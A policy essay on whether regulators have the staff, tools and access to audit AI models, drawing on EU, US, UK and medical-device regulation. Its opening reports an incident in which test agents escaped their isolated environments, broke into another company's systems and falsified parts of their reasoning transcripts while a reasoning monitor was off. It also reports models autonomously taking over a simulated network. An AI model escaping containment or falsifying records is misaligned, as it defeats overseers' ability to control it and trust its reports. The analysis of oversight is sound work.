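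Auditors may have little evidence to work with after an incident. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that they relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning. The agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, and METR couldn't rule out that it had missed better falsifications. The investigators couldn't run the main model again, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either, so nobody could repeat an episode with one detail changed to see what had caused it.

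OpenAI said that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but the system wasn't running at the time. A supervisor could permit an agent only with such monitoring, records that the agent can't edit, and a preserved copy of the model. It could also audit the limits around an agent, such as software that stops the agent from changing a prescription without a doctor's approval. The supervisor would have to test those limits thoroughly, since the agents in July escaped environments that OpenAI had built to contain them.

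## Do regulators have the staff, tools and access?

Many of the researchers who have found hidden faults in test models work for the companies that built the models. They have the weights, plenty of computing power and colleagues who know how the training went. A regulator has to do similar work from outside the company, on a public budget.

A count of technical staff, the easiest measure of a supervisor's audit capacity, can mislead because audits also require legal access, computers and time. Twenty good engineers can run only black-box tests if the law gives them no right to a model's weights. If they have the weights but no computers to run them on, they must use the vendor's, and the vendor can watch what they test. They may also have only a week for work that takes three months. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* that a government can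 have formal authority over digital systems without the technical means to use it. For instance, a regulator can order a company to be transparent but be unable to assess whether it has complied.

A more direct measure is how often a supervisor's auditors find planted faults. An outside body could give them 20 faulty triage models mixed in with some sound ones. If they caught 15 of the faulty models and flagged none of the sound ones, their true success rate on faults of that kind would probably be between 51% and 91%. Even that wide range is more informative than a staff list, though the trial would not show how well the auditors find kinds of faults that nobody thought to plant.

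### How many people an audit takes

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) reports estimates from 11 experts of how many people it would take to audit one advanced general-purpose model, or a significant update to one. Three worked at AI companies, three in regulators' audit teams, two at universities and three at non-profits that do audits. The table gives their estimates for testing the model itself within one to three years, if the risks turned out to be high.

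| Task | Staff | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists probe the model for dangerous capabilities | 10–100 | 1 month |
| Tests for deception, self-replication and similar behaviour | 10–100 | 1 month |
| Studies of how people use the model | 10–100 | 1 month |
| Studies of its wider effects on society | 10–100 | 1 month |
| Standard benchmarks | 3–8 | 1 week |
| Documenting how the developer trained and tested the model | 1–2 | 1 month |
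| Judging the evidence | 3–20 | 1 month |
| Project management | 2–5 | 1 month |

Together these tasks take about 47 to 430 person-months. Adding up the low estimates and the high estimates exaggerates the range, since a real audit is unlikely to match the low estimate for every task or the high estimate for every task. But the total leaves out separate audits of the company's governance, data and security.

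A supervisor that receives *A* applications a year, spends *m* person-months on each, and gets *h* months of audit work a year from each employee needs

*A* × *m* / *h*

employees. With 20 applications, 50 person-months per audit and ten working months a year, that is 100 people. A supervisor with 36 people has 360 person-months, so it can finish seven audits and leaves 13 applicants waiting at the end of the first year. If an audit took 430 person-months, it couldn't finish one.

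Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that developers submit frontier models to a new standards body up to thirty days before release. Each of the four large tasks in the table takes a month, so doing all four within that deadline would require at least 40 people working at once just to collect the evidence.

Auditing a triage model should take far less work. If an audit takes five person-months, a supervisor with two inspectors can do four a year. If forty hospitals each needed a separate audit, some would wait up to ten years. If they bought their models from eight vendors, the supervisor could audit all eight in two years, but it would still have to check that each hospital's model suited the patients there.

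Even a supervisor with enough staff for an average year will have a queue, because applications tend to bunch. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, applications arrive at random and the supervisor handles one at a time, taking an unpredictable time over each. The average time from application to decision is 1/(*c* − *a*) years, where *c* is the number of audits the supervisor can do in a year and *a* is the number of applications a year. With 18 applications a year and capacity for 20 audits, the average is six months. With capacity for 24, it is two months, so extra staff whom a finance ministry might regard as waste cut the delay by two-thirds. Stein and colleagues recommend that supervisors keep some spare capacity of this kind or have a pool of accredited outside experts.

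### Staffing estimates from other industries

Stein and colleagues also estimated staffing from the number of people who audit other industries for the US government. For aviation, they started with the 5,140 people in the part of the Federal Aviation Administration that sets and enforces flight standards. They assumed a third of these people worked on certification, inspection and enforcement, and subtracted a fifth of that group to exclude enforcement. Then they added 452 people who certify aircraft and oversee manufacturers, for a total of 1,822.

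Stein and colleagues divided the number of auditors by the industry's US revenue of $63 billion, which gave about 29 auditors per billion dollars. They then multiplied this by $25 billion, their figure for the US advanced AI industry in 2024, and put a range around the result.

| US regime | Public audit staff | Staff per $1 billion of revenue | Scaled to the AI industry | Technical share of staff | Access to companies' information |
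|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 36 | 66.7 | 1,250–2,000 | 40–60% | On demand |
| Aviation | 1,822 | 28.9 | 600–900 | 70–90% | On demand |
| Medical devices | 1,207 | 6.5 | 100–200 | 70–90% | On demand |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 11 | 13.6 | 250–400 | 70–90% | On suspicion |
| Radio devices | 8 | 0.2 | Under 30 | 20–40% | Limited |
| Credit ratings | 30 | 0.2 | Under 30 | 0–20% | Limited |

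The nuclear estimate is the least reliable because it divides a few dozen people by the small market for cybersecurity at nuclear plants instead of by the plants' revenue. (The paper gives 67 people per billion dollars, but its inputs, 36 people and $0.36 billion, give 100.) The power grid estimate has the same weakness. Aviation and medical devices are better comparisons, and they suggest a staff of 100 to 900. Stein and colleagues conclude that a large jurisdiction such as the US or the EU could need hundreds of auditors, but they call their figures rough first approximations.

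Revenue is also a poor guide to the work involved. If the AI industry earned $100 billion, the same ratios would give about 650 auditors on the medical device pattern and 2,900 on the aviation pattern, but a model that earns four times as much isn't four times as hard to audit. The workload should depend more on the number of models, how often developers update them and how many kinds of harm the law covers.

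### The European Union

The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has the widest powers over general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and restrict a model's access to the market. It can also fine a company €15 million or 3% of its global turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission has also opened channels for complaints from the public, companies that build on the models and whistleblowers, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. These complaints could help a small staff decide what to investigate.

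The staff is small. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit responsible for evaluations. Two months later, the *New York Times* put the AI Office's safety unit at about 40 people, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a short Czech news item, reports that eight think tanks asked the Commission for 160 people by 2030. That is within the range Stein and colleagues derived from medical devices. At 50 person-months per audit, 160 people could audit 32 models a year.

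Thirty-six people may be enough to enforce the EU's current law, because the Commission can choose which models to investigate while the others stay on the market. Under the audit condition, the Commission would have to examine every model, or at least confirm that it could, before the model was deployed. Even a developer with an excellent safety record would have to wait for this.

Some problems come from the law itself, and more staff at the AI Office wouldn't solve them. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about it from a company blog post. The *New York Times* found that it was unclear how the law applied to the incident, because the Act generally exempts tests that a developer does before releasing a model.

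Access to a model doesn't reveal every decision behind a safety claim. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that developers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. The law doesn't require them to disclose these as decisions. An auditor could repeat all of a company's tests, get the same results and never learn that the company had stopped testing as soon as the results looked good. Martino Lena proposes a public list of such choices. Developers could make each choice as they liked but would have to disclose it. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies, and one bill before the US Congress would do the same with American evaluators. An on-site team would be more likely to notice when testing stopped.

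National authorities, not the Commission, supervise most high-risk systems, such as a hospital's triage model, and many countries have been slow to set these authorities up. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had done so. Some of the others may have had working authorities they hadn't reported, so the count is only a rough indication of how many countries were ready. The EU has since postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027, which gives the remaining countries more time. But if the audit condition had applied in March 2026, a vendor in many countries might not have known where to send its application.

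### The United States and Britain

The US government's main testing centre is CAISSI, known until recently as CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. A new director lost the job within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that political appointees could alter or mute its findings, while others think the arrangement could bring it more money and influence.

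Congress doesn't know how much money the centre needs. In June 2026, a House committee approved a bill that would authorise $20 million a year. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called this "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the proposal because nobody could yet say what the right amount was. He also proposed, and withdrew, an amendment to lift a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire. If an expert costs $250,000 a year including overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 experts with nothing left for computers, while $100 million could pay for 400.

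American testers also depend on the companies' goodwill. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* explains that companies grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. A company that disliked a tester's findings could presumably offer less access next time.

The UK AI Security Institute is in a stronger position. The Associated Press's comparison implies a budget of about $80 million a year, and in October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. It tests the most powerful models before release, but it is not a licensing authority, so a developer can release a model without its approval.

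### What a well-funded public body can test

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, published by the UK institute in December 2026, is a good example of what such a body can do. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for testing a model's hacking ability without endangering real systems. The institute built this one to resemble a well-protected company, with no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every run they completed, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

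The conditions favoured the models because OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. The result is therefore strong evidence that the models can attack a hardened but undefended network, but weaker evidence that they could attack one monitored by a security team.

The institute needed people who could build a realistic network, and access to the models without their safeguards. Computing power was less of an obstacle, since the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was only $168. The institute will soon need those network builders again. No model beat its smaller, weakly defended network until April, and eight months later its hardest one no longer separates the best models from each other. A supervisor therefore can't rely on the same set of tests for years.

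This kind of test also works well for finding out what a model can do, because a few successes are enough to show an ability. If both models had failed, the institute would have had to consider whether a better-equipped user could have got better results from them.

### Borrowing auditors

A regulator with too few staff could rely on other organisations' staff, which might reduce the number of public employees it needs. In the table of US regimes, eight public employees oversee the authorisation of radio devices, because private bodies do most of the testing and the government mainly checks the testers.

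Stein and colleagues would divide the work by risk. They think private auditors could review a company's governance and run standard black-box benchmarks, which involve little dangerous information. Public bodies would take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals. This would leave public bodies with the most labor-intensive tasks, while private auditors would run benchmarks that the experts estimate take only a few people one week.

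Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would delegate more. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they propose that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy regulatory services from one of them. The government would set the goals, and the private regulators would compete to find the best ways to meet them. For triage models, a government might decide how many heart attacks a model may miss and how much waiting times may differ between groups. One private regulator might inspect training records, and another might monitor every patient's score. The government would check whether the hospitals under each regulator met the goals, and could withdraw the regulator's licence if they didn't.

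Private regulators could pay market salaries and invest in tools more quickly than a government agency. But companies would have a reason to choose the most lenient regulator, and the government could stop this only if it could measure the regulators' results itself. That is feasible for missed heart attacks, which eventually appear in hospital records. It would work badly for rare catastrophes, because every regulator would have a perfect record until one happened. Private regulators would reduce the number of inspectors the government needs, but it would still need people who can tell a good regulator from a bad one.

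In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The delay gives auditors time to hire and develop methods. However, an annual audit isn't a condition of release, and a developer may release several models between audits.

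SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to a White House deadline of 31 December 2026 for hiring external auditors, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By the same date they are to form internal teams to monitor safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls should follow by the end of January. The commitments are voluntary, and the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet the deadline before any audit has begun. The deadlines add dates to a September accord that Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes as a decision to stick with self-regulation.

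Six large companies looking for auditors at once will compete with governments for the same few people. Talent is likely to be the scarcest resource, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article, because most of the people who can test frontier models properly already work in the private sector. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, concludes that the state needs to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem. By the time the report came out, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI. Private auditing can't add much capacity in the short run if it mainly moves the same experts from one employer to another. Europe has had a similar shortage of notified bodies, the organizations that certify medical devices.

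### Who pays the auditor

An auditor that a company chooses and pays has a reason to please it. Under the White House accord, an auditor who finds a serious fault may not have a contract the following year. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares this arrangement to that of credit rating agencies, which collected fees from the issuers of the securities they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

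Some of the best evidence on how to fix this comes from a field experiment that Stein and colleagues cite. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had someone else recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal, and the factories reduced their pollution.

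The experiment changed several things together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. A chimney is also easier to recheck than a language model, for which a second audit might cost as much as the first. A supervisor could instead include models with planted faults among those an auditor is given, and see whether the auditor reports the faults. This would work only if the auditor couldn't tell these models from real clients' products.

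Other remedies deal with the source of the money. Stein and colleagues would fund auditors from a mixture of public money and industry fees, and note that even a government-appointed auditor can have a conflict of interest if it sells the company other services. The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes that no money from AI companies should fund the work of defining "safe" and "tested", and that their contributions should go to shared testing equipment that every evaluator could use. Protecting the standards first seems sensible, because a biased standard affects every company's audit, while a biased auditor affects only one. But writing standards without the companies' money could be slow, since they have much of the expertise needed.

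Public auditors can also have conflicts of interest. An inspector who hopes for a job at an AI company may be reluctant to make trouble for it, and the salaries these companies offer give inspectors good reason to want such jobs.

### Whether AI can do the audits

AI could ease the staff shortage by doing much of the work. In the experts' low estimate, collecting evidence for the four largest tasks takes 40 of the 47 person-months needed for an audit. If AI cut the human work on these tasks by 90%, an audit would take about 11 person-months, and a staff of 36 could do more than 30 audits a year instead of seven.

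A saving of that size is plausible for some of the tasks. Automated auditors like the one Sheshadri and colleagues used can already run more investigations than any human team could. Studies of how people use a model would be harder to speed up, because researchers have to wait for real people to use it.

Judging the evidence is a different skill, and AI seems much worse at it. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to pick the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would give 50%, and with only 92 pairs a guesser would reach 60% about one time in 25. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models. Two scored close to chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026).

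Auditing differs from comparing research proposals. An auditor who suspects that a triage model misjudges older patients can check the records, whereas a proposal's value may stay unclear for years. The results are still discouraging for the hardest part of an audit, deciding whether the evidence is good enough, and they suggest that models don't automatically get better at this as they improve at other things. People would therefore have to keep doing the judging, and the experts estimate that each audit takes 3 to 20 person-months.

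Independence is a problem for AI auditors too. The most capable models come from the companies that supervisors would be auditing. A supervisor that used OpenAI's model to audit OpenAI would be depending on the company it was checking, and a rival's model might share the same blind spots if its developers had used similar data and methods. A vendor could also write its documentation to mislead a particular automated auditor, much as companies learn what human inspectors look for.

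A supervisor can manage some of this by using several models from different developers, including open-weight ones that it runs on its own computers, and by having people check a random sample of the results. It can also test an AI auditor on planted faults far more often than it could test a human team, which would tire of the exercise and resent it. It could run a thousand trials before relying on the AI auditor and repeat them after each update. Somebody still has to build the faulty models and keep them secret from the companies that developed the AI auditors.

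## What medical device regulation shows

Medical device regulators have reviewed software before sale for decades with limited staff, and more recently that software has included models that nobody can fully explain. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised its first AI devices in 1995. Mesko, in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counts 1,614 devices on the agency's list as of September 2026, about three-quarters of them in radiology.

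### Three routes to the US market

A company that wants to sell an AI device in the United States usually needs the FDA's permission. The route depends on how risky the device is and whether a similar one is already on sale.

| Route | Devices it covers | Main evidence | AI devices authorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Those substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale | Proof that the device is as safe and effective as the earlier one, usually without a new clinical trial | 1,553 (96%) |
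| De Novo | New kinds of device with low or moderate risk | Evidence that the device is safe and effective under the controls the FDA sets for its type | 40 (2.5%) |
| Pre-market approval | High-risk devices | Clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness, often from trials | 21 (1.3%) |

None of these routes requires the company to explain how its model turns a patient's data into an answer. Reviewers judge documents and test results, so American practice is closer to the Edinburgh researchers' position than to the House of Lords committee's.

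The clinical evidence for AI devices is often thin. IntuitionLabs, a software company, cites a study of 691 cleared devices which found that randomised trials were cited for 1.6% of them and patient outcomes were reported for under 1%. The FDA may have seen other good evidence, such as tests on old scans with known diagnoses, but such tests can't show whether patients do better when doctors use the device.

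Judging a device by its resemblance to an earlier one can also let standards slip. Suppose the first triage model catches 97% of heart attacks, and the usual comparison can't reliably detect a drop of one percentage point. A rival that catches 96% could pass as equivalent, and a later product that catches 95% could then pass by comparison with the rival. Requiring every product to catch a fixed minimum percentage of heart attacks would stop this decline.

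### A language model around a fixed formula

In June 2026, UpDoc announced that the FDA had cleared what the company described as the first software device with a patient-facing large language model, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). FDA records show a December 2025 clearance for an UpDoc product that helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin.

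The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes how it works. A clinician chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar targets and the rules for adjusting the dose. Patients report their blood sugar, meals and symptoms by voice or text, and the software computes the dose from the clinician's settings. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) concludes that the language model probably handles only the conversation. (Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies get FDA clearance.)

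The FDA compared UpDoc with d-Nav, an earlier insulin system with the same intended use. The published summary lists clinical studies as "Not applicable". The evidence consisted of usability studies with patients and clinicians, along with documents on the software's design, testing, hazards and cybersecurity. Stanford researchers had run a randomised trial of a voice-based forerunner, but the summary doesn't mention it. According to Innolitics, the public record doesn't identify the language model, its version or the prompts it uses. Reviewers may have seen more than the FDA published, but an outsider can't tell whether, or how closely, they examined the model.

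Confining an opaque model to conversation is a good way to use it. A fixed formula sets the dose, so the model can't invent one, and an inspector can check the formula completely, as with the drug pump described earlier. But the model can still pass the wrong facts to the formula. If a patient says "fifteen" and the software records "fifty", even a correct formula will give the wrong dose. The clinician's maximum limits the damage, but a dose below it can still be too high for a patient whose blood sugar is already low.

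The clearance also covered a plan for future updates, known as a predetermined change control plan. In it, the company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what results are good enough. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, as the FDA explains in its clearance letter to UpDoc.

UpDoc's plan covers six kinds of change, including new languages, newly approved insulins and data from other glucose monitors. Every update must pass all the plan's tests and keep the dosing logic deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same dose. A clean test record applies only to one version, and the plan addresses this efficiently because the supervisor approves the tests once instead of examining each version.

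However, passing every test rules out only failure rates above about 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of tests, and the FDA's summary doesn't give that number. The plan also lets UpDoc change the highest dose that clinicians can set. That limit is one of the main protections against the model's mistakes, so it seems odd to let the company change it without a new FDA review. Clinical experts do have to review each change, and clinicians still choose the maximum for their own patients.

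### Generative AI devices in 2026

A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September 2026, nine months after UpDoc's clearance, that the FDA hadn't authorised any generative AI devices. In 2024, the FDA used the term for devices to which generative AI is "integral", and officials may not think UpDoc qualifies, since fixed rules compute the dose. The agency may also have trouble keeping track. In July 2025, it said in its *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* that it was still developing ways to identify devices that use language models, and encouraged companies to mention this in their public summaries.

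In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might regulate generative AI-enabled medical devices. The agency's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* page says the paper isn't guidance and doesn't change policy. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency had received hundreds of comments by November.

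The paper suggests testing these devices somewhat as medicine tests doctors, who aren't examined on every case they might meet. A device that accepts any question has too many possible inputs to test them all. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes ten areas the tests might cover, from clinical knowledge to how a device performs for patients with different accents. For a triage chatbot, examiners would check whether it recognises an emergency as a conversation develops, and would mark it down for sending everyone to the emergency department. They would also repeat questions in different words to see whether the advice changed. The people or models grading the answers would have to be independent of both the device company and the model's developer.

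Devices might then need confirmation in more realistic conditions. One option is shadow deployment, in which the device processes real cases but its outputs don't affect care. A hospital could run a triage model this way for a winter and compare its scores with what happened to the patients. This would avoid relying on old test cases that no longer resemble current patients, but it couldn't show how nurses would respond to the scores. The most demanding option is a prospective study, which not every device would need.

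None of the ten areas requires anyone to examine a model's weights or activations. The FDA is instead considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for more monitoring afterward. Innolitics strongly supports this change, arguing that a study before sale tests one version on one population, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. It also points out that the change would save companies money, which would benefit its clients.

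Monitoring has to be extensive to replace much testing. Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 answers a month and one in every thousand is dangerous, so about 100 dangerous answers reach patients each month. Independent clinicians who review 300 answers a month have only a 26% chance of seeing at least one of them. Reviewing 3,000 would raise the chance to 95%, but somebody would have to pay for the reviewers. One lawyer told MedTech Dive that the FDA may end up relying heavily on companies to provide updates. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, said that vendors don't always keep their products working well.

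The FDA is already running a pilot, TEMPO, that resembles the deferred audit Gillis and colleagues analysed. According to MedTech Dive, four companies have joined the pilot, which exempts them from authorisation before sale while they collect data from real patients. They must keep and report the data that a later audit would need. The Becker's Behavioral Health article *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* reports that two of the four products use generative AI. One helps clinicians adjust medication for high blood pressure, and the other, made by Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy. But waiting for signs of harm is hard to justify for a therapy service whose users may be in crisis.

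### Where inspection decides legal status

Two provisions of US law come closer to the audit condition, because a product's legal status depends on whether someone can inspect it.

Under section 501(j) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a drug or device counts as adulterated if the owner of the site where it is made delays, denies or limits an inspection, or refuses to let inspectors in. Selling adulterated products is illegal, so the FDA does not have to prove that a product is faulty to act against a company that obstructs an inspection. A legislature could apply the same principle to AI by making it illegal to deploy a model if its developer refuses to give the regulator access to the model's weights or training records.

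The principle wouldn't cover the other obstacles to an audit. As with the EU's duty to cooperate, a company that lets inspectors in has complied, even if they don't understand what they find. The company also doesn't break the law if the FDA has nobody to send. Section 501(j) therefore holds the company responsible only for blocking inspectors, the obstacle it can most easily remove.

The other provision rewards companies whose software a clinician can check. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) page explains that the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. Software that meets four criteria qualifies and doesn't need FDA clearance. One criterion is that a health professional can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, and so doesn't have to rely mainly on them.

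Unlike the audit condition, this test requires that the clinician using the software, rather than a regulator, be able to inspect it. Failing the test also leads to regulation instead of a ban, so the company can still sell an opaque product, but the product has to go through FDA review first.

The test is also less demanding than it sounds. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that companies state the software's intended use, intended patients and required inputs, and describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. A nurse could learn a good deal about a triage model from that information, but not why it gave a particular patient a four. With a points table, the nurse could see why by adding up the points.

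A nurse with a points table still sees only one patient at a time, so letting users inspect software is a poor substitute for an audit when the fault appears only across many patients, such as longer waits for one group.

Most of the AI devices on the FDA's list don't qualify for the exemption because it doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. That rules out nearly all radiology software, even if a radiologist could easily check its advice.

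The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption twice in January 2026. The agency will now be more lenient with certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, according to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). The FDA's commissioner presented the change as a cut in unnecessary regulation, but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes it as more modest because many of the old policies remain. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the agency made the first revision without seeking public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. Because the exemption's scope depends partly on the FDA's interpretation, officials can exempt some products from review without a vote in Congress.

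### Europe's shortage of notified bodies

The European Union has already made sales of medical devices depend on auditors who weren't ready. A 2017 regulation set stricter safety requirements for the devices. Many already on sale needed new certificates from auditors called notified bodies, which first needed new authorisation themselves. The regulation took effect in May 2021, after the pandemic delayed it by a year. Old certificates were due to expire by 26 May 2024.

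The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) reports that only 36 notified bodies had their new authorisation by January 2023. Another 26 applications were in progress, but the process had been taking an average of 842 days. A body that applied that month could expect to start work in spring 2025, almost a year after the deadline.

| Notified bodies' workload | Number |
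|---|---|
| Applications received by October 2022 | 8,120 |
| New certificates issued by October 2022 | 1,990 |
| New certificates expected by May 2024 | About 7,000 |
| Old certificates expiring from January 2023 to May 2024 | About 21,400 |

The expected total implies that notified bodies were issuing about 260 certificates a month. At that rate, the roughly 6,100 applications still without a certificate would have taken almost two years to clear, even if nobody else had applied. A manufacturer at the back of the queue in October 2022 would have waited until about September 2024 and missed the deadline.

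More auditors would have reduced the EU's problem but not solved it. Notified bodies had received far fewer applications than there were certificates about to expire, so many manufacturers hadn't yet applied. Small and medium-sized companies were especially likely to be unprepared, according to a recital reproduced by EU Monitor.

Before it changed the deadline, the EU let notified bodies carry out part of an audit remotely and removed some obstacles to hiring qualified staff. The Commission also postponed the first full reassessment of the notified bodies themselves, to free staff at those bodies and at the authorities that assess them. These reassessments had begun to take staff time away from audits, so postponing them saved time but also meant less checking of the auditors.

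These measures weren't enough. If the certificates expired, manufacturers could no longer put the devices on the market, and patients might go without them. According to ACRP's *EU Adopts New Approach to Medical Device Regulation Deadlines* (2023), the EU's health commissioner called shortages of life-saving devices "a risk that we cannot take".

In March 2023, the EU extended the deadlines to December 2027 for higher-risk devices such as implants and December 2028 for the rest. EUbusiness explains that the safety requirements stayed the same. The Commission proposed the extension only for safe devices whose manufacturers had already taken steps towards the new certificates. Team-NB (2023), an association of notified bodies, says it had been evident since the end of 2021 that the original deadline was impossible to meet. The EU therefore took more than a year to act on a problem its auditors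 could see. In December 2025, the Commission proposed a broader reform of the device rules.

The extension came before most of the old certificates were due to expire, so nobody found out how many products the original deadline would have removed. The Commission's warning of shortages was a forecast, and the Commission prepared its proposal too quickly to do a dedicated impact assessment. But the forecast was plausible enough for the EU to extend its deadline. Some implants could stay on sale under old certificates for more than ten years after lawmakers decided that the old rules weren't strict enough.

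The extra time went to products already on the market. A start-up with a new device had no old certificate to extend, so it still had to wait for a notified body. A shortage of auditors can therefore protect older products from competition with newer ones that might be safer, and delay checks on the older products.

### What carries over to general-purpose models

Device regulators can decide what to test because a company has to say what its device is for. In its discussion paper, the FDA proposes to evaluate the finished device as patients or clinicians will use it, not the underlying model by itself. Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024) raises the problem of defining the product when regulating frontier models. The FDA's approach largely solves this problem for a triage tool, but not for a frontier model, which might also write software or answer questions about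 chemistry. Harms are also easier to predict for an insulin calculator than for a frontier model, because doctors know what a wrong dose can do.

The 510(k) route would be a bad model for frontier AI. Developers release new models because those models can do things that earlier ones couldn't. A regulator that assumed GPT-6 Astra was about as safe as GPT-5.6 Sol would have missed Astra's new ability to take over the UK institute's hardest simulated network. Plans for future updates have a similar limit, since a developer can't list abilities it doesn't expect. They could still work for narrow changes, such as support for another language.

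A confidential file on the underlying model is a more promising idea. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that the FDA's paper lists limited visibility into other companies' models among the risks of these devices. The agency suggests that model developers could send it details of a model's architecture, training data, known failures in healthcare and future updates. The FDA would keep this file secret from the device company but use it when reviewing the device, and the same file could serve every product built on the model.

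The FDA proposes to make these files voluntary, but acknowledges in its paper that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". A legislature could instead require a file before anyone used a model in a medical device. Large developers might then decide that hospitals bring in too little revenue to justify the disclosure, and hospitals would have fewer models to choose from. Developers would be less likely to refuse to disclose under a rule covering all high-risk uses, because they would lose many more customers.

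Europe's experience suggests that governments should authorise auditors well before the rule takes effect. If authorisation took 842 days, an auditing body that applied in August 2024 would receive it only in December 2026, after developers had replaced the models it was preparing to audit. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report that favours seriously considering an approval rule for frontier AI, also recommends several preparatory steps before governments apply one.

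The comparison with Europe is less worrying for new models than for those already in use. If a supervisor can't audit a new model in time, its customers can usually keep using the old one, as long as the developer still offers it. The EU's deadline threatened devices that hospitals were already using and might not have been able to replace. An audit condition that suddenly applied to every model in service would create the same pressure to relax the requirement.

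## What data protection and the courts show

European data protection authorities usually act after an organisation has started using people's data, but Article 36 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) sometimes requires the organisation to consult them first. This duty applies to controllers, the organisations that decide why and how to use personal data, such as a hospital that runs a triage model on its patients.

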